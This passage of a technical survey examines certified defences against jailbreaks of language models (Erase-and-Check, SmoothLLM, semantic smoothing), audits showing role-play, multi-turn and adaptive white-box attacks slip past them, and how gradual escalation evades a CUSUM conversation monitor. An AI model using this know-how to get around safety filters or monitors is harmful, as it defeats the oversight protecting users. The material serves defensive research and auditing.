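Seferis and colleagues tried to reduce the number of copies needed for LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures. The attacker could alter only the picture, and a second language model judged whether each answer was harmful. They report that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual are enough "with minimal loss". In their tests, though, 100 copies gave only about half the radius that 10,000 did. This roughly matches the unanimous votes above, where the radius was 0.75 with 100 copies and 1.60 with 10,000, a ratio of 47 percent.

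Using 100 copies instead of 1,000 may still make sense when a modest radius is enough. On four A100 chips, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38. The time stayed near 1.6 seconds for up to about 50 copies because the chips processed them in parallel. A small batch can also show early that a full run would be pointless. For one of the harmful requests, the model mostly gave harmful answers under noise, so no number of copies could have certified a refusal.

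The certificate survives the judging model's mistakes if the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate, and that rate is below half, because the errors then only make the majority look smaller. Errors in one direction can invalidate the certificate by making the majority look larger. For example, if the judge misses 10 percent of harmful answers but never labels a harmless answer harmful, it will report 82 percent harmless answers when the true share is 80 percent.

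The vote has to run every time someone uses the system, not only when a certificate is computed. With a threshold of one half, about a hundred copies are enough to recognise a prompt for which the true share of harmful votes is 69 percent. With a threshold of one in 22,000, a prompt exactly at the threshold would produce no harmful votes in 10,000 copies 63 percent of the time. Reducing that risk to 1 percent takes about 100,000 model calls for every prompt that turns out to be harmless.

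## Certificates that assume where the attack sits

Random smoothing allows for changes to tokens anywhere in the prompt, but it certifies only a small radius and requires many model calls. A developer who assumes more about the attack can prove more with less computation. In the autumn of 2023, two research groups assumed that a jailbreak consists of a harmful request plus some extra text, such as the gibberish that automated attacks append, and one group deleted the extra text while the other scrambled it.

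### Deleting the extra text

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced Erase-and-Check, which puts a harm filter in front of the model. Against suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the remainder. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

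Suppose an attacker adds three tokens of gibberish to "how do I break into my neighbour's house". With d = 3, the filter checks four versions of the prompt, the last of which is the question without the gibberish. If the filter classifies that version as harmful, the system blocks the prompt.

The theorem generalises this. Let EC and filter equal 1 when they flag a prompt and 0 when they don't. For harmful requests P from any collection,

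average of EC(P + α) ≥ average of filter(P), for every suffix α of at most d tokens

If α has j tokens, deleting j tokens from the end of P + α leaves exactly P. Since j is at most d, Erase-and-Check runs the filter on P at some point, so it flags P + α whenever the filter flags P. If the filter's answers are partly random, Erase-and-Check is at least as likely to flag P + α as the filter is to flag P. Falcon's vocabulary allows about 10^96 suffixes of 20 tokens, and 21 filter calls cover them all.

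Computing the guarantee doesn't require running an attack, only measuring how often the filter recognises plain harmful requests. Llama 2, with an instruction to classify prompts, flagged 92 percent of the 520 requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged all 120 held-out test requests. The theorem turns these rates into certified rates, but they were measured on only one collection of requests. A perfect score on 120 requests is compatible with a true rate as low as 97.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

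Erase-and-Check can certify longer suffixes than a majority vote could because it treats a prompt as harmful if any shortened version is flagged. Kumar and colleagues show that requiring a majority of the shortened versions to look harmful would limit the certificate to suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. The one-flag rule is acceptable in their setting because a user gains nothing by making a harmless prompt look harmful. Someone who writes a hostile web page might, though, if they want to stop an assistant from working.

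### False alarms and filter calls

Every extra version gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. If it had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each version of a harmless prompt, checking 21 versions would produce a false alarm 19 percent of the time. The measured false alarm rates were lower because the versions are similar, so the mistakes tend to coincide. With d = 20, about 97 percent of harmless prompts passed the Llama 2 filter and 98 percent passed the DistilBERT filter.

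Some false alarms follow from the theorem itself, because the guarantee covers every suffix. That includes suffixes that make a harmful request harmless, as "Do not answer this" can. For example, "How do I kill a child process" is an ordinary programming question, but removing the last word leaves a question that any sensible filter flags, so Erase-and-Check has to block the original.

Kumar and colleagues reduced false alarms by training DistilBERT to treat shortened versions of harmless prompts as harmless. For the programming question, that would mean training the filter to pass a question about killing a child. Shortening rarely made the harmless prompts in their tests look harmful, because ChatGPT had written them on subjects such as Marie Curie and solar energy. The 98 percent is therefore weak evidence of how the filter handles harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

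The number of filter calls depends on where the extra tokens may sit. For a 50-token input and d = 3, it is:

| Position of the attacker's tokens | Filter calls |
|---|---|
| At the end | 4 |
| In one block anywhere | 148 |
| Scattered anywhere | 20,876 |

The last figure is 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600, the number of ways to delete zero, one, two or three tokens out of 50. With d = 20, the total would be about 114 trillion. In the tests, DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt for up to six scattered tokens, and those prompts averaged only 14 tokens. For the same six-token limit, a 50-token prompt would need about 18 million calls.

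The theorem also leaves a small gap, because it covers tokens added to a prompt, while users type characters. Someone who adds "boat" directly after "neighbour's house" may turn the last token into "houseboat", and deleting that token also removes "house". The filter then never checks the original question. Deleting single characters instead of tokens would close the gap but require more calls to the filter.

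The certificate assumes that the attacker leaves every token of a recognisable harmful request in place and in order, and adds at most d tokens where the filter's deletions can reach them. Under this assumption, the result is a proof about the filter procedure that holds for any attack algorithm and any model behind the filter. But nobody can enforce the assumption in a chat window, where the same person writes the request and the extra text. Software can cap the length of a message, but it can't make a user phrase a request recognisably. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), makes the same point about an attack with no removable part, against which the theorem remains true but offers no protection.

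### Scrambling the extra text

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that jailbreak suffixes found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known automated search for them, are brittle. Randomly changing 10 percent of a suffix's characters could cut the attack success rate on two small models from 98 and 51 percent to below 1 percent.

The SmoothLLM defence makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defence has no information about where a suffix might start. The model answers every copy, and a judge program labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. If more than half are jailbreaks, the user receives one of those answers. Otherwise, the user receives one of the others.

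Let α now be the probability that the attack fails on a single copy. The defence then succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies, the defence succeeds if the attack fails on at least five. If α is 0.8, this happens about 99.4 percent of the time, and if α is 0.1, about 0.2 percent. Voting therefore improves a good defence but weakens a bad one. When α is 0.1, a single copy would stop the attack 10 percent of the time.

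To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. Then α is simply the probability that the random changes hit the suffix often enough. For Llama 2, the attacked prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With q = 10 percent, the defence redraws 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. The guarantee then depends heavily on k:

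| Changes needed to break the suffix (k) | Attack fails on one copy | Vote of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 39% | 34% |
| 12 | 9% | 0.1% |

A difference of four characters in k separates a strong guarantee from none. The attacker's suffix determines k, not the defender, and an attacker can look for suffixes that still work after more changes. Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and use it mainly to choose N and q. The result is conditional on a property measured in known attacks, so it is not a proof about the model.

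The 99.4 percent figure also applies to only one attempt. SmoothLLM makes new random changes to the prompt each time, so an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times has about a 47 percent chance of getting through at least once. A limit on repeated prompts would help, and the operator can enforce that limit.

Scrambling harmless prompts also lowers accuracy. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5 percent of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent.

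### From "always fails" to "usually fails"

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) used Llama 2 and Vicuna to test strict k-instability, the assumption that attack success drops to zero at some number of changes. As the number of changes grew, attack success fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero, so they concluded that the assumption rarely holds.

They replaced it with a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the jailbreak still works with a probability of at most ε. The chance that the attack fails on one copy is then

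α ≥ (1 − ε) × (probability that at least k suffix characters change)

Setting ε to zero gives back the original condition. The paper also corrects a misprint in the earlier formula for α, which used the number of changed characters instead of the suffix length.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 at least 95 percent of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The attack's measured success rate after k random character changes roughly follows 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which falls below 5 percent at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10 percent, the formula gives α ≥ 0.93. They recommend ten copies, but their formula gives 99.5 percent with two, because a tie counts as a success for the defence.

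These percentages are too optimistic, because the curve averages over many attacks while the definition concerns a single suffix. Suppose 5 percent of suffixes survive every change and the other 95 percent never survive. The average is still 5 percent, but the vote always fails on the resistant suffixes, so it stops only 95 percent of all suffixes however many copies it uses. An attacker who finds a resistant suffix will keep using it. To justify the calculation, a tester would have to measure ε separately for each suffix and report the worst value.

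The measured k also depends on how the defence scrambles the text. When it replaces one continuous stretch of characters, the fitted curve is 0.165e^(−0.112k) + 0.043. Reaching 5 percent takes 28 changes, but the defence in the example makes only 24, so it has no guarantee at that level. The curve also flattens more slowly and at a higher level for PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, because PAIR's prompts work through their meaning, which a few typos don't change.

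The new condition describes real attacks better, but a defender still couldn't enforce it without controlling which suffix the attacker sends. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence, and they advise refitting the curve for every combination of model and attack. Their result still depends on attacks that someone has already collected.

### A fixed system prompt and a radius of 14.6 tokens

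Certified semantic smoothing, which Cheng and colleagues published in February 2026, drops the assumption that a jailbreak has a fragile suffix. It divides the input into a structural part (the system prompt and the markers that separate messages) and the user's text. In each noisy copy of the input, it hides tokens only in the user's text, by preventing the model from attending to them, so the developer's instructions stay intact. Cheng and colleagues first train the model on partly hidden prompts so that it learns to infer a request from what remains.

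The assumption is that the attacker cannot alter the structural part and changes at most R tokens of some reference prompt. The developer's software can enforce the first condition in an ordinary chat window, but not for an API customer who writes the system prompt. Nobody enforces the second condition. A valid certificate of this type would prove a property of the smoothed model with a stated statistical confidence, without assuming anything about known attacks. The reported average radius of 14.6 tokens has no valid proof, as the masking bound showed.

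A large certified radius also conflicts with what the requests mean. The harmful requests in AdvBench, one of the two collections in the tests, average 16 tokens by Kumar and colleagues' count, and many start with "Write a". If those two words were one token each and a 16-token request that starts with them had a certified radius of 14, the label would have to stay "harmful" even after the other 14 tokens were replaced. The filter would therefore have to block every 16-token prompt that starts with "Write a", including a request for a poem about the sea.

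The semantic ceiling for AdvBench requests averaged only 2.12 tokens. The similar figure of 14.60 for requests repeated five times is a coincidence, because Cheng and colleagues report no such repetition.

The 14.6 may refer to attacked prompts that already include a suffix of about 20 tokens, but the extra length doesn't raise the upper limit. Such a prompt would have around 36 tokens, and although 14 changes could leave the harmful request untouched, they could also alter the words that make it harmful.

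Changing the voting threshold would not remove the limit on the radius either. With 30 percent of the tokens hidden, each copy of a 16-token request hides five. If an attacker changes six tokens, every copy shows at least one changed token, and the worst possible filter could give a different answer on all the copies. Each copy of a 36-token request hides 11, so 12 changes could have the same effect.

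The median radius was 8, well below the average, so a minority of prompts with very large radii must have raised the average. Hiding more tokens would permit a valid certificate but would greatly reduce accuracy. When the method kept only 10 percent of the tokens, a valid proof could have covered at most six changes, whereas Cheng and colleagues report a median of 28. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was then 34 percent, compared with 68 percent when the method kept 90 percent of the tokens.

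### Scrambling and then repairing

Scrambling a prompt to disrupt an attack also makes the prompt harder for the model to read. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) adds a repair step. The defence randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then rewrites the copy, for example by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or summarising. The model answers the repaired copies, a judge labels each answer a refusal or not, and the majority decides.

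The repair made the defence much less damaging to ordinary use. Vicuna followed 38.1 percent of the instructions in a standard test without any defence, 19.8 percent with SmoothLLM, 19.3 percent with Erase-and-Check and 36.7 percent with disrupt-and-rectify smoothing. With ten copies, disrupt-and-rectify smoothing took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for an undefended model.

The guarantee in the title concerns the vote. If α is the probability that one repaired copy leads to a refusal, the vote produces a refusal with a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever

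α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, this requires α to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but under the exact formula for the vote, about 0.70 is enough. For the faster version with two copies, the theorem requires a probability of 1.37, which is impossible, so that version has no guarantee at this level.

The theorem is correct, but it starts from α, and α is what a defender needs to know. To connect it with the amount of scrambling q, Lin and colleagues assume that refusals grow at least in proportion to q:

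α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq

They call L a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. It therefore gives a maximum for the growth in refusals, but the argument needs a minimum. The inequality is thus a separate assumption about how the model responds to each attack, and whether it holds again depends on which prompt the attacker chooses. A jailbreak that works through its meaning may survive because the repair step tries to preserve meaning.

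A developer can estimate α for known attacks by sending many scrambled and repaired copies of each one and counting the refusals, so this guarantee is conditional in the same way as SmoothLLM's. The condition failed for some of the attacks in the paper. PAIR still succeeded on 20 percent of requests to Vicuna. Under the theorem, it would have succeeded on at most about 5 percent if α had reached 0.89 for every prompt.

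## Checking whether real attacks stay inside the bound

A certificate helps only against attacks inside its disturbance set, so it matters whether real attacks fall inside that set. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit that checked this for six defences. These included SmoothLLM, which scrambles copies of a prompt and takes a vote, and Erase-and-Check, which runs a harm filter on shortened versions of the prompt.

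### An audit with jailbreaks from the internet

Pratap and colleagues collected 100 single-message jailbreaks, mostly from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. All were semantic attacks, such as role-play scenes and hypothetical scenarios, which they define as prompts that read like ordinary text and still work after a short part is deleted. A second set of attacks spread a harmful goal over four messages. They tried the attacks on six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and collected 13,800 records.

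Before looking at the results, they wrote down each defence's assumption and predicted how the data would look if the attacks broke it. For Erase-and-Check, they predicted that deleting more tokens would make no difference, because there was no suffix to delete. For SmoothLLM, they predicted that the vote would do no better than the undefended model, because changing a few characters doesn't alter the meaning of a role-play scene.

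They also tested three defences that have no proven guarantee against jailbreaks. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30 percent of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over the responses to the resulting prompts. Semantic smoothing takes a vote over the responses to paraphrases of the prompt. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability, which includes most machine-made suffixes. The table gives the attack success rates for single messages.

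| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of the other four models | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 1.0% | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% | 4.0% | 13.16% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 0% | 10.66% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 0.4% | 16.00% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 1.6% | 11.53% |

No defence changed the overall average by more than 2.7 percentage points. With Erase-and-Check, the rate was 13.16 percent whether the defence deleted up to 10, 30 or 50 percent of the prompt, even though the largest setting removed about 198 tokens. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records. Its inventors had warned that it misses prompts written by people.

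The guarantees for Erase-and-Check and SmoothLLM assume a suffix that the defence can delete or disrupt. These attacks have no such suffix, so both theorems are still correct but don't apply here.

The audit deliberately used only attacks with no removable part, so the conditions were bound to fail. Its results therefore don't measure what share of real attacks a certificate covers. But most of the prompts were already public, and their writers had not tailored them to any of the six defences, so an attacker doesn't need special skill or knowledge to leave these disturbance sets.

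### What the averages conceal

Phi-4 and Granite 4.1 account for nearly all the successful single-message attacks. With no defence, the other four models refused all 100 prompts, so adding a defence could only leave their results unchanged or make them worse. Pratap and colleagues count 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence in which attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. Seven of the 11 involve those four models. In the ten combinations involving Phi-4 or Granite 4.1, where improvement was possible, six results improved and four got worse.

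Some of the increases probably weren't caused by the defence. Erase-and-Check can only block prompts, yet DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0 to 11 percent when it was in place. More likely causes are variation between runs, or differences in how the researchers set up or labelled them. Increases like this also make Erase-and-Check look ineffective on average, because they cancelled out a drop in Phi-4 and Granite, where successful attacks fell from a combined 80 to 63 out of 200. A drop of that size would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time, so it is weak evidence that the filter helped.

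The identical rates at all three depths may also be less informative than they look. Fresh answers from a model usually vary a little, so exactly equal rates suggest that the three settings shared one set of answers. In 283 records, every shortened version counted as unsafe, so the published method should have blocked the prompt, yet 91 of those records were successful jailbreaks. Either "unsafe" means something other than the filter's verdict, or the tested program differs from the published one.

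The largest single-message increase was Phi-4's rise from 24 to 38 percent with SmoothLLM. On its own, this increase has a p-value of about 0.03. But if none of the 30 comparisons reflected a real effect, we would expect about one to reach that level by chance, and Pratap and colleagues don't correct for this. They suggest that scrambled text weakens refusals the model learned on clean text. SmoothLLM's majority vote could also raise the rate, even without scrambling. If a jailbreak works on 70 percent of single answers, it works on a majority of ten answers about 85 percent of the time. Running the vote on unscrambled copies would distinguish between the two explanations.

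The evidence is stronger for Granite, where self-denoised smoothing cut the attack success rate from 56 to 28 percent (p < 0.001). This fits poorly with the prediction that the model would rebuild the attack from the visible words. One of the six defences may therefore have helped one model considerably, although the defence's developers never claimed a certificate against jailbreaks.

All of these figures depend on Llama Guard 3, an automated safety classifier that labelled each answer. Three people checked a subset, but the paper doesn't state how often they agreed with the classifier.

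### A monitor that rarely raised the alarm

For the attacks spread over four messages, Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that rereads the conversation after each message. The monitor's developers had not specified how to combine the evidence from several messages, so the audit added a standard rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each message gets a score ℓ, which is positive if the message looks like part of an attack and negative if it looks ordinary. The monitor keeps a running total that never drops below zero:

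G(i) = max(0, G(i−1) + ℓ(i))

CUSUM keeps a running total of message scores that can't fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 3 and every message scores 1, the alarm comes at the third message. If every message scores −0.5, the total stays at zero. For a given rate of false alarms, CUSUM's worst-case delay is provably close to the shortest possible, provided that scores average above zero during an attack and below zero otherwise. An attack made of polite, harmless-looking questions does not meet that condition.

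The attacks succeeded in 2,526 of 6,000 conversations, or 42.10 percent. The monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those, or 12.11 percent. Its developers had reported a 93 percent success rate on their own benchmark, where the individual steps of an attack looked more suspicious. With no defence in place, DeepSeek-R1 had refused every single-message attack. The four-message attacks succeeded in 75.7 percent of its conversations, so its single-message result poorly predicted its resistance to longer attacks.

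These numbers don't show how much the monitor helped, because Pratap and colleagues didn't run the same attacks with the monitor switched off. The monitor also raised 523 alarms in conversations that did not end in a jailbreak, which the paper counts as false alarms. But all 6,000 conversations appear to have been attack attempts, so the 523 alarms are weak evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary users. If an alarm ended the conversation, some of the 523 may have stopped attacks that would have succeeded.

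The 12.11 percent also combines two versions of the monitor, one that looked for keywords and one that used a language model to score messages. The auditors used their own stopping rule, so the figure may not apply to the monitor as its developers ran it. The result still illustrates that an optimal stopping rule can't make up for scores that fail to separate attacks from ordinary conversation.

### Attackers who know the defence

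The audit used existing prompts, whereas Chen and colleagues tested a white-box attacker who has full knowledge of the model and its defence and searches automatically for a 20-token suffix. They attacked 50 requests from AdvBench and defined robustness as the share that the model still refused.

The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. In the first column of results, the attacker built the suffix against the undefended model, then tried it on the defended one. In the second, the attacker built the suffix against the defended model directly.

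| Defence | Suffix built without the defence | Suffix built through the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% refused | 0% refused |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 98% | 0% |
| Trained safety text in the prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Random masking | 100% | 80% |
| Random token replacement | 100% | 82% |

On all three models tested, the first four defences in the table, which are deterministic, were only 0 to 2 percent robust against the white-box attack. The randomised defences, including SmoothLLM, were 62 to 88 percent robust. Testing with only the first kind of suffix would have made all six defences look almost perfect.

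To succeed often, the search had to include every part of the defence. In tests against the perplexity filter with 100 search steps, the attack succeeded on 88 percent of requests when it searched through the whole system, and on 8 percent when it searched on the model alone. Results also depended on the random starting conditions. In three runs that differed only in those conditions, one version of the search succeeded on 42, 82 and 4 percent of the same 50 requests, so a single failed attack is poor evidence that a defence works.

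The figures probably overstate how well randomised defences work. The search changes one token at a time and keeps the changes that improve its score. A randomised defence alters the prompt differently on every run, so the score changes even when the suffix doesn't, and the search can't distinguish a better suffix from a chance improvement. Chen and colleagues report that the search did not converge reliably even after 1,000 steps. Masking scored higher than SmoothLLM, but they doubt that it is safer. They think it probably just adds more randomness, which makes the search harder.

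They also give direct evidence that the search missed suffixes within the 20-token limit that can change the filter's verdict. Adding a short, plain instruction not to answer was enough to get a harmful request past the masked harm filter. That suffix does little damage by itself, because the request no longer asks for an answer. But it shows that the 80 percent is only an upper limit on robustness, and the true figure could be lower by an unknown amount.

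Attackers can reduce the effect of randomness by averaging. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (*Breaking certified defenses*, 2020) attacked image classifiers protected by random smoothing and scored each change to a picture on 400 noisy copies at once. The text search considers up to 512 candidates at each step, so 100 steps require up to 51,200 evaluations. Averaging each evaluation over 400 copies would raise this to about 20 million. That is a lot of computation for a research paper testing many combinations, but an attacker who needs only one working suffix might accept it, or might manage with fewer copies.

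Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a fixed list of phrases, so their results could overstate or understate the attacks' success. This method would count a useless answer as a successful attack if it contained none of the phrases, and would count an answer that apologised before helping as a refusal. The near-zero results therefore show that the attacks removed the usual refusals, but not that every answer was dangerous.

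None of these attacks tests the certificates that the same researchers computed. The suffixes were 20 tokens long, while the certified radii for Llama-3-8B in the comparable suffix setting averaged below 7 substitutions. The certificates also apply to a filter's decisions, whereas the attacks measure the model's refusals. For 20-token suffixes, the attacks give an upper limit on robustness, but no certificate gives a lower limit above zero.

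### A certificate can protect a wrong label

Attacks can fall outside a certificate's disturbance set. Cullen and colleagues raise a different objection, that a certificate measures only the distance to the nearest change of label, so it can also hold for a label that is already wrong.

They give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same answer 75 percent of the time. Suppose that answer is "cat" and the tester uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With enough noisy copies to measure the 75 percent precisely, the smoothing formula gives every picture a certified radius of about 0.34, including every picture of a dog.

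Ghiasi and colleagues showed that attackers can produce such cases deliberately by making broad, smooth changes in brightness that are numerically large but hard to notice. In one example, the classifier mislabelled the altered photograph and gave it a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. On small pictures, with noise of 0.5, the average radius was 0.65 for altered pictures and 0.47 for unaltered ones. On larger photographs, it was lower for the altered ones, at 0.38 compared with 0.61. An operator therefore can't recognise attacks by looking for unusually small radii.

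The certificate proves that any attack that changed the label moved the photograph by more than 0.24. Distance is the same in both directions, so if the original photograph had been within 0.24 of the altered one, the classifier would have given both the same label. Cullen and colleagues' conclusion that the existence of a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input is therefore slightly too strong. As Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, the certificate was technically correct, but it failed to protect the operator because nothing kept the attacker within 0.24 of the original.

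This is also the basis of the best reply to the objection. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, distinguish between testing a classifier and using it. In testing, someone knows the correct labels, so a picture counts towards certified accuracy only if the classifier's answer is both correct and certified. A classifier that always answers "cat" has a certificate for every test picture, but if half the pictures show cats, its certified accuracy is 50 percent. When the classifier is in use, the operator can make it withhold its answer unless the certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget. Any label it gives is then the one it would have given the original input, though that label may be wrong.

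Mangal and colleagues describe resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for a secure system. They value proofs because a test against known attacks is valid only until someone finds a better attack. The white-box results support this, since one change in the attacker's method reduced several defences from 100 percent to zero. A certificate for a stated set stays valid when attack algorithms improve.

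Refusing to answer without a certificate is a bigger drawback for text than for pictures. A question about breaking into one's own house is one word away from a question about breaking into a neighbour's, so a correct filter can't certify the first as harmless against a one-word substitution, and the rule would reject it. Most practical methods also sometimes fail to find a certificate even when no change within the limit would alter the label, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that an input is dangerous.

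The reply is therefore little help to an operator who sees only the final prompt and has no enforced limit on the attacker. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, but worry that people will hear "guarantee" and neglect other protections. This risk is a reason to publish the disturbance set, and the share of attacks that fall inside it, next to any certified figure.

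### An audit procedure

Pratap and colleagues recommend that, before anyone relies on a defence, the tester write down the defence's assumption, do the arithmetic, measure harm as well as benefit, and include at least one attack spread over several messages. The following procedure extends theirs with safeguards against the problems above.

1. Turn the assumption into a yes-or-no question. For Erase-and-Check it might be: "Does this prompt contain an intact request that the filter recognises, followed by at most 20 tokens?" A tester should sort the attacks with this question before seeing which of them succeeded. If two people often sort the same attack differently, the assumption is too vague to audit.

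2. Check that the vote is large enough to certify anything. Suppose all N copies receive the same label. At a two-sided level of 5 percent, the lower confidence bound on the true share is 0.025^(1/N). This is 0.478 for five copies and 0.541 for six, so a unanimous vote needs at least six copies to prove a majority. With seven copies the vote still has to be unanimous, and with ten copies one may disagree. (A one-sided 5 percent test would need five copies.) Six copies prove only that the label has a majority at the starting prompt. To certify even one substituted token with a threshold of one half, the noise would have to mask about 96 percent of the tokens.

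3. Test the configuration that people will use. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the model and the attack the same and changed only an ordinary system prompt, for example by giving the model a conscientious personality. The success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B rose from 2 to 58 percent. Another attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54 to as little as 2 percent. A result for a model without a system prompt may therefore be wrong in either direction for a product that has one.

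4. Choose attacks of several classes. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sort jailbreaks into seven classes by how they work, including searches guided by the model's scores, rewriting by another language model, role play and other persuasive framing, and gradual steering over several messages. An audit should cover the classes that matter for the product and include attacks tailored to the defence. For a randomised defence, the tester should average the attacker's score over many copies and repeat the search from different starting points.

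5. Run every test with and without the defence, more than once. Repeated runs show how much the success rate changes when nothing else does, which would have helped to explain DeepSeek-R1's rise from 0 to 11 percent. Harmless requests belong in the test too. Xu and colleagues point out that a defence can score well by always giving safe but useless answers.

6. Compare the judge with people, answer by answer. One common measure is the difference between the success rates that the judge and the people report, but errors can cancel out. Suppose people find 20 successful attacks among 100 answers and the judge also finds 20, but only 10 are the same. The difference in rates is zero, although the judge missed half of the real successes. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, would be 0.375, where 1 means perfect agreement.

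7. Report the results separately for attacks inside and outside the disturbance set. A success outside the set means that the assumption failed. A success inside it, against a label that the certificate was supposed to protect, points to an error in the proof or the program, unless it falls within the certificate's stated chance of being wrong. These need different repairs, and a combined success rate hides which one is necessary. The tester should also keep the certified radii of individual inputs private. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used published radii to construct smaller successful changes than earlier attacks had found.

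Step 7 also gives the share of all attacks that the proof covers. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 percent of the attacks in a sample have the form that Erase-and-Check requires, and the filter recognises the plain request in 92 percent of those. The proof then covers

0.30 × 0.92 = 27.6 percent of all attacks

A developer who advertised "92 percent certified" would be correct about attacks inside the set, but a reader could easily take the number to mean all attacks. The other 72.4 percent of all attacks won't necessarily succeed, since the model may refuse them or the filter may catch them, but no proof guarantees either outcome.

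In this example, a perfect filter would raise the covered share only to 30 percent. With the current filter, bringing 60 percent of attacks inside the set would raise it to 55.2 percent. The developer would gain more from software that restricts what attackers can send than from a better filter.

The 27.6 percent is an average, like the share of time that the heated room stays within its limit under random weather. If the 30 percent comes from a sample of 100 attacks, the true share could plausibly be from 22 to 40 percent, which puts coverage between about 20 and 36 percent. Attackers who learn the rule can also change their methods. If a role-play prompt works and takes no more effort to write than a suffix, they have no reason to stay inside the set, and coverage can fall towards zero while the filter still recognises 92 percent of plain requests.

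## Conversations and the model's internal state

A certificate for one prompt doesn't cover a conversation, because each answer depends on all the earlier messages. Pratap and colleagues found that a model can refuse every one-message jailbreak and still fail against attacks spread over four messages. In control terms, the conversation so far is the state, the next user message is the disturbance, and the model's own reply becomes part of the next state.

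### How a small push grows

Let x be the distance between the state of the conversation and where it would have been without an attacker. Suppose each message adds at most one unit, and each turn multiplies the existing deviation by a fixed gain a:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 1

Starting from zero, the largest deviation after n turns is 1 + a + a² + … + a^(n−1).

| Gain | After 3 turns | After 10 turns | Limit per message that keeps x within 3 for ten turns |
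|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | just under 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 4.75 | 113 | 0.026 |

The heated room has a gain of 0.5, so the effects of old draughts fade. With a gain of 1.5, earlier effects grow, and the attacker's first message accounts for 38 of the 113 units. We can therefore infer little about the total effect from a limit on each message unless we know the gain.

Crescendo, an attack described in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), begins with innocuous requests and escalates so gradually that no single turn looks unsafe. *THRD* (2026) adds that the model's own earlier replies can make later harmful answers more likely. A filter that reads each message separately checks the size of the disturbance w but not the model's state x.

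### What is known about the gain of real models

The gain of a network is its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks. Researchers instead bound the constant of each layer and combine the bounds.

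Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited these bounds throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter language model, with a proven gain below 10, predicted the next token correctly 21 percent of the time, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model of that kind. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264.

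The true gain is probably far smaller, because multiplying worst cases layer by layer overestimates it, as it did with interval bounds. A small proven bound on the gain seems to help when researchers can get one. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers that were both 45 percent accurate, one with a bound of 15 and the other with a bound of 7,619. The first kept more of its accuracy as attacks grew stronger.

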